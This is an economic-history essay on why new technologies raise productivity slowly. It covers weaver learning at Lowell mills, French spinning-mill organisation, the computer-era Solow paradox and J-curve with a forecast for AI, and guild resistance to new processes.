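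The table shows output of plain, coarse cotton cloth at American mills. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Year | Looms per weaver | Yards per loom-hour | Yards per weaver-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810 (handloom, estimated) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1819 | 1.84 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 1835 | 1.84 | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| 1855 | 3.43 | 3.8 | 13.0 |
| 1879 (water-powered mills) | 5.08 | 3.73 | 18.9 |
| 1879 (steam-powered mills) | 6.0 | 4.13 | 24.8 |
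| 1901 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 37.2 |

The figures for 1835 and 1855 come from one room of 144 looms at the Lawrence Company in Lowell. Output per weaver rose by about 80 per cent in those twenty years, although each loom made slightly less cloth. Apart from possible small refits, the company kept the same looms until 1867. Its payroll records show how much each weaver produced each month, so Bessen could follow individuals as they learned.

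### From two looms to three

During a depression in early 1842, the Lowell mills experimented with giving each weaver more looms, and the Lawrence Company required three per weaver from June. Even experienced weavers could not keep up, so the mills slowed the looms by about 15 per cent. The looms took about a year and a half to return to their old speed and output. If weavers had already known how to run three looms, the mills would have avoided this loss.

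New weavers also took longer to learn when they tended more looms. Bessen compared 50 weavers who started between 1833 and 1836, mostly on two looms, with 30 who started between 1842 and 1855, on three or four. Both groups improved quickly at first and then more slowly, over six months or longer, but the second group took longer to reach its full output. Weavers in that group had to spot faults sooner and decide which loom to attend to first.

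Bessen describes this with a curve on which the gap between a new weaver's output and a trained weaver's shrinks by the same proportion each day. In its simplest form,

output after x days = full output × (1 − e^(−x/L))

where L measures how long learning takes. After L days a weaver reaches 63 per cent of full output, and after 3L days 95 per cent. The total cloth lost during training equals L days of full output.

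He puts this loss at 2,783 yards for a weaver on two looms and 10,502 yards for one on three. A trained weaver working 12.5 hours a day at the mill's normal output per loom made about 96 yards a day on two looms and 144 on three, so L is 29 days for two looms and 73 days for three. On this curve, a weaver reached 95 per cent of full output after three and a half months on two looms and about nine months on three.

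### How long a weaver had to stay

A mill recovered the cost of training weavers only if they stayed long enough. Suppose a mill has six looms, which it can staff with three weavers running two looms each or two weavers running three each. Each weaver costs $150 a year, and each yard the mill fails to weave costs it 2 cents. Once the weavers are trained, both arrangements produce the same amount of cloth.

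| For six looms | Two looms each | Three looms each |
|---|---|---|
| Weavers | 3 | 2 |
| Wages per year | $450 | $300 |
| Cloth lost in training a full set of weavers | 8,349 yards | 21,004 yards |
| Value of that cloth | $167 | $420 |

Assigning three looms to each weaver saves the mill $150 a year in wages but costs an extra $253 whenever the mill trains a new set of weavers. The change pays off if weavers stay longer than about 20 months (253 / 150 = 1.7 years). If lost cloth costs the mill only 1 cent a yard, the extra training costs half as much, and weavers need to stay only about ten months.

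By 1842, according to Bessen, cloth had become much cheaper relative to wages, so the output lost in training mattered less, and mills were keeping experienced weavers for longer. In *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers* (2003), he concludes that assigning three looms to a weaver would have been unprofitable earlier. Mill owners who stayed with two looms in the 1830s were therefore probably right, like the farmers who kept their horses in the 1920s.

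Before 1842, most Lowell weavers were young women from New England farms who came for a few years and could usually read and write. Afterwards, mills increasingly hired people who lived in the town, including Irish immigrants, many of them illiterate. Literate weavers learned faster, but local residents stayed longer, which became more valuable as mills assigned more looms to each weaver. An invention's economic impact can thus depend on a change in who works in a factory and how long they stay, even if the machine needs no further improvement.

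### Better machines or better workers

To separate the contributions of machines and workers, Bessen first estimated how much time each major invention saved. He used trade publications and weaving manuals, and timed tasks on working looms in museums. A device that kept the cloth at its proper width, for example, raised output per weaver by about 23 per cent in 1825. Together, the inventions of the nineteenth century would have multiplied output per weaver by about 4.6, but output per weaver actually rose about 25-fold.

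He then used 14,315 monthly records of individual weavers at the Lawrence Company to look for improvements that his list of inventions had missed. After he allowed for experience and the number of looms, output barely grew between 1835 and 1855. Two known technical changes, an automatic adjustment of thread tension and a better machine for preparing cotton, added at most about 7 per cent over the twenty years. The table gives his estimates of growth in percentage points a year.

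| Source of growth in output per weaver-hour | 1835–55 | 1800–1900 |
|---|---|---|
| More looms because wages rose relative to the cost of capital | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Learning by weavers | 2.5 | 1.0–1.6 |
| Inventions and other changes | 0.3 | 1.5–2.1 |
| Total | 2.9 | 3.2 |

Learning accounted for a third to a half of growth over the whole century, and for most of it in the middle of the century, when mills adopted few inventions. These figures come from a 2008 draft of *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (Bessen 2012). The published version also attributes much of the growth to better workers, who spent less time monitoring the looms.

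However, the 2.5 points are a remainder, not a direct measure of skill. The payroll records show that weavers eventually produced as much cloth per loom on three looms as they had on two. To attribute this to learning, Bessen has to rule out other explanations.

The most obvious alternative explanation is that weavers worked harder. Some historians have argued that mill owners forced them to, and that Irish immigrants were less able to resist than the farm women. But 95 per cent of the weavers who accepted a third loom in 1842 were still literate New Englanders. The mill also kept paying the same rate per piece until August, so weavers had the strongest incentive to work hard in the first months. Output did not clearly rise until early 1844, after two cuts in the rate. This fits learning better than effort alone, although Bessen accepts that weavers may have worked harder too.

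Factory work could require new skills and still need less skill than the craft it replaced. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023), in *De-skilling*, used an American government survey from 1899 and found that powered machinery reduced the skill manufacturing required. Bessen, in *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?*, argues that automation removed some of a weaver's tasks but made skill at the remaining ones more valuable, much as computers did later. Both can be true, since a few months of training could matter greatly to a mill and still be far less than the years an artisan spent learning a trade.

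### Why skill spread slowly between mills

Much of the knowledge was tacit, meaning that people had learned it on the job and could not easily write it down. Looms needed delicate adjustment because they reacted to humidity, temperature and yarn quality, and a drawing would not show which surfaces were causing a problem. Bessen describes a museum specialist in Lowell who taped over one rough surface after another on an old loom until its shuttle stopped flying out.

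William Gilmore, a mechanic who had worked on looms in England, came to the United States in 1815 and was one of the first to build them there. James Bessen says in an interview in Lee (2011), *James Bessen on the Great Stagnation*, that even Gilmore needed a year or more to do so. Mills also had to know how to maintain and modify their looms and train people to use them. Bessen says that for several decades the successful mills were the ones with this knowledge, which the industry took a long time to standardise.

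Until mills used similar machines and methods, an employer could not be sure that a weaver trained elsewhere would be productive. Weavers had less reason to learn skills that other employers might not pay for. An active market for experienced weavers would solve both problems, but it could discourage training, because a mill that paid for a weaver's first months of training could lose her to a competitor.

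Skills were partly transferable even in this period. Bessen estimates that recruits with previous experience were as productive when they started at the Lawrence Company as if they had already worked there for about 80 days. On the curves above, that would put a weaver at about 94 per cent of full output on two looms and 67 per cent on three. Some recruits may have gained their experience in the same company or in similar mills nearby, so the result does not show how well skills transferred between regions.

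Later differences between countries show how little output depended on the machine. In the first decade of the twentieth century, mills in many countries used similar looms, mostly from British makers, and ran them at similar speeds. But each American weaver tended several times as many looms as a weaver in Japan or China. Gregory Clark, an economic historian, attributes such differences to how hard people worked, while Bessen thinks training explains them better. National averages cannot settle this, because high wages could lead mills both to demand more effort and to invest more in training.

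### Learning to organise French spinning mills

Spinning gave owners a larger organisational problem. Before mechanisation, women mostly spun cotton at home, and merchants brought them the fibre and collected the yarn. The British spinning machines of the 1760s and 1770s needed water or steam power and closer supervision, so owners had to bring workers into mills. French entrepreneurs knew about the machines and could buy them from French makers by the early 1800s, but nobody could sell them a proven mill design.

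*Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) compares 340 French spinning mills in 1806 with 528 around 1840. In 1806, the value of output per worker was 8.7 times as high in a mill at the 90th percentile as in one at the 10th. By 1840 the ratio had fallen to 3.2. The industry improved mainly because its worst mills disappeared. Output per worker almost quadrupled at the 10th percentile but rose by only about 40 per cent at the 90th.

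The researchers compared textile mills with metalworks and paper mills, which had operated in dedicated plants long before 1800. These industries also adopted new technology from Britain, but they could fit it into existing plants.

| | Cotton spinning | Metallurgy | Paper milling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1806–40 | 1811–40 | 1794–1840 |
| Growth in output per worker | about 130% | about 100% | about 40% |
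| Plants that survived | 5% | 38% | 12% |
| Places with a single plant that kept one in the same industry | 13% | 53% | 25% |

The study reports the growth rates as 82, 68 and 33 per cent, but these are differences in logarithms, which understate large percentage increases. In metallurgy and paper, good and bad plants improved by roughly similar proportions. Errors in the early surveys are therefore less likely to explain why the gap between them narrowed in cotton, unless the cotton survey was unusually inaccurate.

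Mill owners had to arrange machines so that cotton moved smoothly from one process to the next. Floors had to be wide enough for one person to work two spinning machines back to back, and walls had to withstand constant vibration. Large windows were important because gas lamps could ignite cotton dust. Owners also had to find a way to pay people whose output depended on the rest of the line. Some paid teams, while others hired whole families. Around 1830, British mills settled on paying more than the going wage to encourage effort.

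Floor plans of 58 French mills show that owners experimented with designs and then settled on similar ones. Mills built before 1820 had up to seven storeys and ranged from squares to long, narrow rectangles. Later mills mostly had about three storeys and were about twice as long as they were wide. The sample may not be representative, because it includes only 29 mills from each period and most were probably large or well known. The plans are still the most direct evidence that owners were learning about buildings as well as machines.

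The age of the mills helps to distinguish these two kinds of learning. In 1806, mills younger than the median age of three years were 58 per cent more productive than older ones. If the main difficulty had been learning to run the machines, the older mills should have done better because they had more practice. The younger mills' advantage remained after Juhász and colleagues allowed for size, machinery per worker and the type of spinning machine. By 1840 it had disappeared. Later founders could copy layouts that worked, but some earlier owners could not use this knowledge because they had already invested in worse layouts. Some owners of steam-powered factories were held back in the same way when electrification made their buildings outdated.

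A mill also tended to be more productive if it was close to one of the best mills. This pattern was strong in 1806 but weak by 1840, and it was much weaker in metallurgy and paper from the start. It remained when Juhász and colleagues allowed for local advantages in water power, coal and forests, but they do not claim to have proved cause and effect. Historical cases suggest that skilled workers could have spread knowledge between nearby mills. After English engineers built a spinning mill in Toulouse, other local entrepreneurs hired some of them, and some opened their own mills nearby. Britain restricted the emigration of skilled workers, and British manufacturers did not start to publish their best methods in manuals until the 1830s.

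### High wages as an explanation of mechanisation

The economic historian Robert Allen gives a different reason why mechanised spinning took hold in Britain before France. British wages were high relative to the cost of capital and energy, so a machine that saved labour could be profitable in Britain but not elsewhere. Higher wages similarly gave American owners more reason to build electric factories in the 1920s. Critics reply that British workers may have earned more because they produced more, in which case their labour did not cost more for the same output.

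Allen's argument may explain why French owners adopted spinning machines later, but it does not explain why the mills using them differed so much in productivity. For wages to explain those differences, they would have had to vary enormously between neighbouring mills. When Juhász and colleagues compared mills only within the same region, productivity still grew almost twice as fast in the least productive tenth of mills as in the most productive tenth. Allen accepted that people had to invent the cotton mill as well as its machinery, so his explanation is compatible with theirs.

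Bessen tested whether rising wages led mills at Lowell to replace weavers with looms. Weavers' hourly pay rose by only 9.6 per cent between 1835 and 1855. Because it was hard to substitute looms for weavers, he estimates that this would have raised the number of looms per weaver by just 1.3 per cent, but the number rose by 86 per cent. But he argues that wages also affected training, because higher pay relative to the price of cloth made it worth teaching each weaver to run more looms. English mills, which paid less, assigned fewer looms to each weaver, although British unions also resisted increases in the number.

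A shortage of labour does not always speed up mechanisation. *Labor scarcity, technology adoption and innovation* (2024) used differences in cholera deaths across nineteenth-century France and found that scarcer labour led to more technology adoption in agriculture in the short run, but not in industry. The study attributes this difference to the effect of scarcity on people's skills, which suggests that comparing wages with machine prices is not enough to explain adoption.

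### Why weavers' pay lagged behind their output

Lowell weavers produced about 80 per cent more an hour in 1855 than in 1835 but earned less than 10 per cent more. In his 2015 book *Learning by Doing*, Bessen attributes such delays in pay growth to the slow development of a market for the new skills. While methods differed between mills, a skilled weaver had few other employers who would pay for what she knew. Once methods became standard, mills had to compete for experienced weavers, and pay rose.

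The mills could recruit farm women and then immigrants, and a surplus of these workers might also have held weavers' wages down. A general surplus of labour is not enough to explain this, because unskilled men's wages rose by 23 per cent over the same twenty years, more than twice as much as weavers' pay. The Lowell figures cannot separate the effect of a surplus of women and immigrants from Bessen's account, because the mills changed whom they hired in the same years as they extended training.

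Others blame the weavers' weak bargaining position. Mills cut piece rates by 28 per cent after introducing the third loom, so a weaver who produced 50 per cent more cloth earned only about 8 per cent more. A failed strike in 1834 had shown how little power the weavers had. However, Bessen estimates that the share of output going to owners of capital fell from 42 per cent in 1835 to 38 per cent in 1855. If that is right, owners did not keep most of the gain. Competition between mills passed much of it to buyers through cheaper cloth.

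None of these explanations for Lowell accounts for living standards across Britain. The economic historian Voth estimates that British consumption per person, adjusted for longer working hours, hardly changed between 1760 and 1830. Most British workers then were not machine weavers, so the slow growth of a market for weaving skills could have affected only a small part of that consumption. The pay of experienced weavers who changed employers would be better evidence for Bessen's explanation. If their skills became easier to transfer, new employers should have paid them increasingly more than beginners as the industry's methods converged.

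## Computers and the investment that statistics miss

The output the Lowell mills lost while weavers learned to run a third loom was in effect an investment, although nobody recorded it as one. Similar unrecorded investment by American firms that bought computers may help explain why productivity grew slowly for about twenty years while computers spread, but economists have offered several other explanations.

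### The Solow paradox

In July 1987 Robert Solow, a pioneer of growth accounting, wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists call this the Solow paradox. American firms had by then spent billions of dollars on computers, but output per hour had grown by only about 1.5 per cent a year since 1973. Before that slowdown it had grown by 3.4 per cent a year, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

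Growth in US output per hour revived in the mid-1990s. The table, from the Economic Policy Institute's *Contributions to growth in labor productivity, 1973–2008*, breaks this growth down by source, in percentage points a year. IT (information technology) includes software and communications equipment as well as computers.

| Source of growth | 1973–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More IT equipment per hour worked | 0.46 | 1.09 | 0.60 |
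| TFP growth in making IT | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| TFP growth in other industries | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| Other capital, skills and adjustments | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Growth of output per hour | 1.47 | 2.51 | 2.50 |

The revival ended around 2004, but the last column doesn't show this because it averages fast years with slow ones. American output per hour grew by about 2.8 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004 but only about 1.3 per cent from 2005 to 2016. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022) reports that growth also slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries. Few people expected the slowdown. Around 2007, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh forecast that American private-sector productivity would grow by about 2.5 per cent a year over the next decade.

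### A small share of the capital stock

Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, argued that people had expected too much of computers. Between 1970 and 1992 the stock of computers, adjusted for quality, grew by 27.6 per cent a year (measured in logarithms), but computers earned only 0.6 per cent of business income. Growth accounting multiplies these two figures to estimate computers' contribution to growth, which was about 0.16 percentage points a year. Productivity growth had slowed by about 1.5 points in the early 1970s, so computers could have offset only about a tenth of the slowdown.

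Computers looked more important than they were because their prices fell so fast. At 1987 prices, they made up 17.8 per cent of business investment in equipment and buildings in 1993. Their share of what firms actually spent that year was 7.6 per cent, and they made up only 2 per cent of the value of the capital stock.

Much of the income from computers also went on replacing them. A computer had to bring in 36.6 per cent of its value each year, because it lost 24.3 per cent through obsolescence and its owner needed a further 12.3 per cent to match the return on other capital. After subtracting the cost of obsolescence, Oliner and Sichel put the contribution of computers at only 0.06 points a year.

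They then tried assumptions that were more favourable to computers:

| Assumption | Period | Contribution (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Computers earn the same return as other capital | 1970–92 | 0.16 |
| Investment also brings very large benefits to other firms | 1970–92 | 0.32 |
| Computers earn 81 per cent a year, as in one study of large firms | 1987–91 | 0.35 |
| Computers cause the whole wage premium of people who use them | 1984–89 | 0.38 |
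| Software and computer staff count too | 1987–93 | 0.40 |

The economist Alan Krueger found that people who used computers at work earned 10 to 15 per cent more than others. The share of workers who used them rose by 12.8 percentage points between 1984 and 1989. If computers alone made each new user 15 per cent more productive, average productivity would have risen by 1.92 per cent in five years, or 0.38 per cent a year. The true figure should be lower, because computer users were probably also better trained.

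This explains the weak effect before 1990 well, but it was a poor guide to what came next. In 1994 Oliner and Sichel thought that buying more computers and software would probably not raise growth much. By the time they wrote *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000), business investment in computers, adjusted for quality and inflation, had more than quadrupled since 1995. They estimated that IT equipment was adding about 1.1 percentage points a year to output growth, up from about 0.5 in the early 1990s. Their method takes the quantity of computers as given, so they could not have used it to predict when firms would find it worthwhile to buy so many more.

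### Output that statisticians may have missed

Some economists suspected that official figures left out some benefits of computers, such as more convenient banking. Oliner and Sichel tested this by assuming that statisticians missed a dollar of output from computers for every dollar they recorded. That assumption only doubles computers' contribution to growth, from 0.16 to 0.32 percentage points a year.

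Errors in measuring services also affect GDP less than one might think, because many of the services that use computers most are sold to other businesses, and GDP counts only final products. On this basis, financial services other than insurance made up just 3.3 per cent of GDP in 1992. An official committee had already complained in 1961 that price statistics were slow to include new products and to allow for better quality. The products in question then included televisions and synthetic fabrics. Mismeasurement could explain a slowdown in growth only if it had become much worse, and Oliner and Sichel found little reason to think it had.

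### Reorganising the firm

Studies of individual firms suggest that many got the full benefit of computers only after changing how they worked. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, in *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth*, examined 600 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over a single year, adding computers raised output by about as much as their cost would predict. In the version they published in 2003, the gain was up to five times as large when measured over five to seven years. They concluded that firms gradually made other investments, such as new procedures and training, that made their computers more valuable.

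Errors in the data could produce part of this pattern, because miscounting a firm's computers distorts a one-year change more than a seven-year one. But the size of the long-run gain is also a reason to suspect unmeasured costs. If computers earned several times their cost with no other spending, firms should have bought far more of them.

More direct evidence comes from a 2002 study by Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, who asked large American firms how they organised work. Firms with more computers tended to give teams more authority and to employ more educated staff. Computers also raised output more in firms organised this way.

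Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found in 2012 that American-owned firms in Europe got more out of IT than other foreign-owned firms. The advantage was greatest in the industries behind the American productivity revival, such as retail and wholesale trade. When an American company took over a European workplace, its IT became more productive, but takeovers by other foreign companies had no such effect. The researchers attributed most of the difference to how American firms hired, promoted and dismissed staff. Since all these firms operated in Europe and could buy the same equipment, this is strong evidence that management affected the return on computers. It is weaker evidence about delay, because the American firms may not have needed years to learn these practices.

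### Making computers and using them

The revival of the late 1990s might also have come mainly from the factories that made computers, with little benefit to the firms that bought them. Robert Gordon, an economist who doubted the importance of computers, argued this in 1999. With later data, he estimated that productivity in computer manufacturing grew by 35.1 per cent a year after 1995 and that the industry produced 1.5 per cent of business output. Before 1995 the figures were 25.1 and 0.9 per cent. The industry's contribution to national productivity growth therefore rose by

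0.015 × 35.1 − 0.009 × 25.1 = 0.3 percentage points a year

Oliner and Sichel reached almost the same figure for computer makers, 0.26 points, but disagreed with Gordon about the rest of the roughly 1-point acceleration. They attributed nearly half a point to firms' growing use of IT equipment, so making and using IT together explained about two-thirds of the acceleration. Gordon thought much of the acceleration was a temporary effect of an economic boom and the lasting part was only about 0.5 points, most of it due to computer makers.

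Productivity growth after 2000 counts against Gordon's view. The boom ended in a recession in 2001, but output per hour grew as fast in 2000–08 as in the late 1990s, and more of the growth came from industries that did not make IT.

Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors gave the sceptics better support in 2014. They left out computer makers and compared the remaining American manufacturing industries by how heavily they invested in IT. They found little sign that productivity grew faster in the heavy investors after the late 1990s. Where output per worker did rise faster, it was because output fell and employment fell even more, which one would not expect if computers were making factories more competitive. But their study covered only manufacturing, and Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen found large gains in retail and wholesale trade. Both results can be correct if shops and warehouses had more to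 gain from computers than factories did.

### Computers compared with steam

Crafts argues that the real puzzle is why anyone expected so much of computers so soon. He cites later estimates by Oliner and Sichel that making and using IT added 0.68 percentage points a year to the growth of American output per hour from 1974 to 1990. Steam never added more than 0.38 points a year in Britain. IT also accounted for half of all American productivity growth in those years, so the slowdown must have come mainly from the rest of the economy.

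The comparison favours computers somewhat, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality and nobody has done the same for steam engines. Crafts estimates that this adjustment adds a little under 0.1 points to the contribution from using IT and a similar amount to the contribution from making it. Without the adjustment, the total would still be about 0.5 points.

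Crafts has shown that computers had a large effect by historical standards, but how quickly it came depends on the starting date. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, point out that engineers had invented the transistor and worked out the basic design of computers by the end of the 1940s. The surge in productivity came about fifty years later. That lag is still shorter than the 80 years steam took after Watt's patent.

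### The productivity J-curve

David argues in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and The Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that false expectations, poor measurement and slow reorganisation are compatible explanations, because the arrival of a general-purpose technology is likely to involve all three. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) connect the last two in *The Productivity J-Curve*. In their model, uncounted spending on reorganisation makes measured productivity growth too low when a new technology arrives and too high later, when the reorganisation brings returns. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises in a J shape.

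Suppose that firms produce goods and services worth Y, which statisticians count, and improvements to their own organisation worth Z, which they do not. If K is capital, L is labour and U is the stock of past improvements, then

Y + Z = A × F(K, L, U)

where A is true TFP and F is the production function. Rearranging this for Y, converting it into growth rates and subtracting the contributions of K and L, as statisticians do, gives

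measured TFP growth ≈ true TFP growth + u × growth of U − z × growth of Z

Here z is the value of uncounted investment and u is the income that past improvements earn, both relative to measured output. The approximation works best when z is small. When firms first adopt the technology, they have few past improvements, so u is close to zero. At this stage z is growing fast, and the last term pulls measured TFP growth below the true rate. Later z levels off and the last term disappears. By then the stock of improvements is large and may still be growing, so measured TFP growth rises above the true rate.

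Suppose a firm has 100 workers. In the first year, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the firm's work around its computers. In the second year, they return to production, and the new methods add $1.2 million to output. For simplicity, suppose also that the new methods are useful only for that year and that the firm's other inputs do not change.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
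| Workers making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Workers redesigning the firm | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Goods produced ($ million) | 10.0 | 9.0 | 11.2 |
| Redesign work, at cost ($ million) | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total output ($ million) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Output due to the redesign ($ million) | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Measured TFP | 100 | 90 | 112 |
| TFP with the redesign counted as capital | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Measured TFP falls by 10 per cent and then rises by 24 per cent. True TFP does not change, because the firm invested $1 million and got back $1.2 million, as it might have done from a new machine. But customers do receive 10 per cent fewer goods in the first year, and better accounts would show only that the firm was also building something.

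Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate unrecorded investment. If investors value a firm's computers and software at more than they cost, the difference may represent the training and reorganisation that came with them. By this method, true TFP in the United States was 15.9 per cent higher than the official level at the end of 2017. In their 2018 working paper, they put the gap at 11.3 per cent at the end of 2004 and found a substantial effect for software, a smaller one for computer hardware, and a small but growing one for AI. Share prices can also be high because investors are too optimistic or a firm faces little competition, so the method may overstate the gap.

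Even if the estimates are right, they explain only part of the slow growth. The gap widened by about 4 per cent between 2004 and 2017, which adds roughly 0.3 points a year to TFP growth, while growth in output per hour slowed by about 1.5 points. If the whole 11.3 per cent gap had built up between 1973 and 1995, it would account for about 0.5 points a year, or a third of the 1.5 points lost in the early 1970s. The gap could explain more of that earlier slowdown only if it had been larger in 1995 and had then shrunk.

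Another problem is that uncounted investment also grew rapidly outside the slump it is supposed to explain. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007), in *Explaining a Productive Decade*, found that counting intangible investment makes growth look even faster in 1995–2000 and somewhat slower after 2000. Firms were therefore adding to their uncounted investment most rapidly in the late 1990s, when measured growth was already strong.

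The J-curve fits the next few years better. After 2000, firms cut back on IT, yet TFP growth outside the IT industries more than doubled, as one would expect if earlier reorganisation was raising productivity. Another likely reason, according to Oliner and colleagues, is that firms were cutting costs and restructuring because their profits were under pressure.

Some of the missing investment is no longer missing. American national accounts have counted software as investment since a revision in October 1999.

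### When the slump is real

Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg had already described a two-phase pattern in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998), but in their model the early slump is real. A new general-purpose technology is useless until people have developed enough complementary inputs for it. In the first phase, workers leave production to develop these inputs while manufacturers continue to use the old technology, and output and productivity grow slowly or fall. In the second phase, manufacturers have enough inputs to switch, and growth picks up.

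A later paper, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, models industries adopting the technology one at a time. Each industry that adopts it has to develop its own inputs, so the economy goes through a series of smaller slumps and recoveries before a long period of growth. The paper compares this with the history of the transistor, which makers of hearing aids and computers adopted early and the telephone and car industries adopted late.

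If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right about the Solow paradox, better accounts would remove much of the early dip in productivity, but in Helpman and Trajtenberg's model the dip would remain even with better accounts. In both models, the public gets no early benefit because people spend time preparing to use the technology before it gives customers more to buy.

It is hard to say how large such a slump would be. In 1999 Michael Kiley, an economist at the Federal Reserve, assumed that installing computers disrupts a firm's normal work. He estimated that this disruption had outweighed the benefit of computers every year since the mid-1970s, and that computers would add about half a percentage point a year to growth once the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel replied that his model exaggerates the disruption from the transition, because even old computer systems need a lot of support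 and training. Their own method assumes no disruption. The truth probably lies between the two, but economists cannot tell from national data where it lies, because the disruption and the benefits occur at the same time.

### Goldman Sachs's estimate and its extension to AI

*Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a July 2026 research note by Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs. Peng compared American industries during the spread of computers and found a J-curve. IT slightly reduced productivity growth for the first four years and made little difference for the next four. The gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked in year 12, at about 0.6 percentage points.

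Peng gives three reasons for the delay. Semiconductors and telecommunications equipment stayed expensive through the 1980s. Some uses, above all the internet, were worth little until many people had joined. The most important reason was the need to reorganise work. Each dollar of hardware needed at least $1.70 of intangible investment in software, data and new ways of working, but spending on reorganisation did not rise strongly until the mid-1990s. The industries that eventually gained the most were those that had invested the most in redesigning their work, not those that had bought computers first or spent the most on them.

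The note then applies the same timetable to AI. If the 2022 launch of ChatGPT corresponds to the 1981 start of the personal computer business, significant gains would arrive around 2030 and peak around 2034. Peng finds that firms are buying AI hardware faster than they bought IT equipment at the same stage, but seem to be reorganising more slowly than they did in the 1990s.

These dates depend heavily on matching 2022 to 1981. Twelve years after 1981 is 1993, two years before the national revival began. The industries in Peng's data may therefore have started their J-curves at different times, as each began to invest heavily. A single starting date for AI would be misleading too. Starting from 1981 also shortens the lag, because the first commercial personal computers went on sale in 1974. Counting from 1974, the revival took about 21 years to begin, and the same interval after ChatGPT would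 end in 2043.

The forecast also rests on one historical episode, in which falling prices, the growth of the internet and reorganisation all happened together. If expensive components caused much of the delay, cheaper AI could raise productivity sooner, but if reorganisation caused most of it, lower prices would help less. Goldman Sachs earns money from companies and investors with large stakes in AI, so it has a financial interest in its forecasts, although this one is less optimistic about timing than many of those investors would like. The bank still expects AI to raise productivity growth meaningfully over the next decade.

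## Resistance by incumbents and restrictive regulation

In most of the cases so far, people were slow to adopt a technology because using it was not yet profitable. People sometimes also try to stop others from using a technology, as dockworkers and freight regulators did with shipping containers. Economic historians have blamed this kind of opposition for very long delays. Riots and restrictive laws are easy to find in the historical record, but it is much harder to show that they delayed a technology's effects by decades.

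### Who loses and how they object

In *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, Mokyr (1997) argues that most resistance comes from people who have good reason to expect a loss. Skilled workers have the most to fear, because a machine can make a trade they spent years learning worthless, and learning another gets harder with age. Small producers can lose their independence if a new method works only in a large factory.

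Owners of old machinery resist less often, because they can buy the new kind. British mill owners with good water sites lost money as steam spread, but they could install steam engines themselves. Owners are more likely to object if only some of them can afford to switch. In eighteenth-century Norway, fishermen opposed fishing with several lines, which was more productive, because only the better-off could pay for the boats and tackle.

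If a technology gains more for the winners than it costs the losers, the winners could in principle compensate them. Mokyr finds that they rarely do so directly, since it is hard to identify the losers and measure what they have lost. The market gives losers no veto either. A farm labourer can decline to buy a threshing machine but cannot stop a farmer from buying one. Losers therefore try to move the decision elsewhere, and Mokyr describes how a society decides about new technology as a mixture:

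decision = a × market + b × authorities + (1 − a − b) × popular vote

Here a is the share of decisions left to buyers and sellers, and b is the share made by parliaments, courts, expert panels or even mobs. Licensing, special taxes and safety laws lower a. Some reduction in a is unavoidable, because governments build the roads and run the armies that use new technology.

### Guilds and the size of the market

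Guilds were associations of craftsmen or merchants that, in many European towns, controlled who could practise a trade and which methods they could use. Ogilvie (2014), in *The Economics of Guilds*, sees guilds as the outcome of political conflict over who gets what, and notes that some survived long past 1800. Other historians emphasise that guilds trained apprentices and passed on technical knowledge, and the same guild could fit both descriptions.

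Desmet and Parente (2013), in *Resistance to Technology Adoption*, offer a formal account of when guilds could hold out. Suppose a new process saves a firm s on each unit and the firm sells Q units. Installing the process costs F, and overcoming the workers' resistance costs a further R. The firm might spend R on buying workers off, on lobbying, or on moving to the countryside, where guilds had no authority. In simplified form, there are three outcomes:

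| Saving from the new process | Outcome |
|---|---|
| s × Q is less than F | The firm does not want the process, so workers need no guild |
| s × Q is between F and F + R | Workers form a guild and block the process |
| s × Q is more than F + R | The firm adopts the process and the guild disbands |

If the process saves £1 a unit, F is £1,000 and R is £2,000, a guild can block the process while the firm sells between 1,000 and 3,000 units. In the full model, firms grow with the market, because competition lowers their profit on each unit and they must sell more to cover their fixed costs. The delay is therefore longer when the market grows slowly. If the firm's sales grow by 1 per cent a year, the guild can block the process for about 110 years, the time sales take to rise from 1,000 units to 3,000. At 5 per cent a year, it can do so for about 23 years.

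The model predicts that guilds should be most common in medium-sized markets. Desmet and Parente tested this with records of 1,385 guilds in 55 Italian cities between 1300 and 1850, using a city's population as a measure of its market size. Until the mid-eighteenth century, cities with guilds had about 35,000 people on average and cities without them about 10,000. By 1825 the cities without guilds were the larger group.

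This is weak support for the theory. Governments abolished 90 per cent of the guilds whose end has a known cause, often throughout a whole state at once. Desmet and Parente reply that governments could do this only after growing markets had weakened the guilds, which is plausible, but their data cannot test it. When they compared cities within the same state using yearly data, the decline of guilds in larger cities was no longer statistically significant, although it was in some other versions of the analysis. Their half-century estimates also imply that a city became more likely to have a guild as it grew, until it reached about 58,000 people, which few Italian cities did. The records also do not show whether any of these guilds blocked a new technology.

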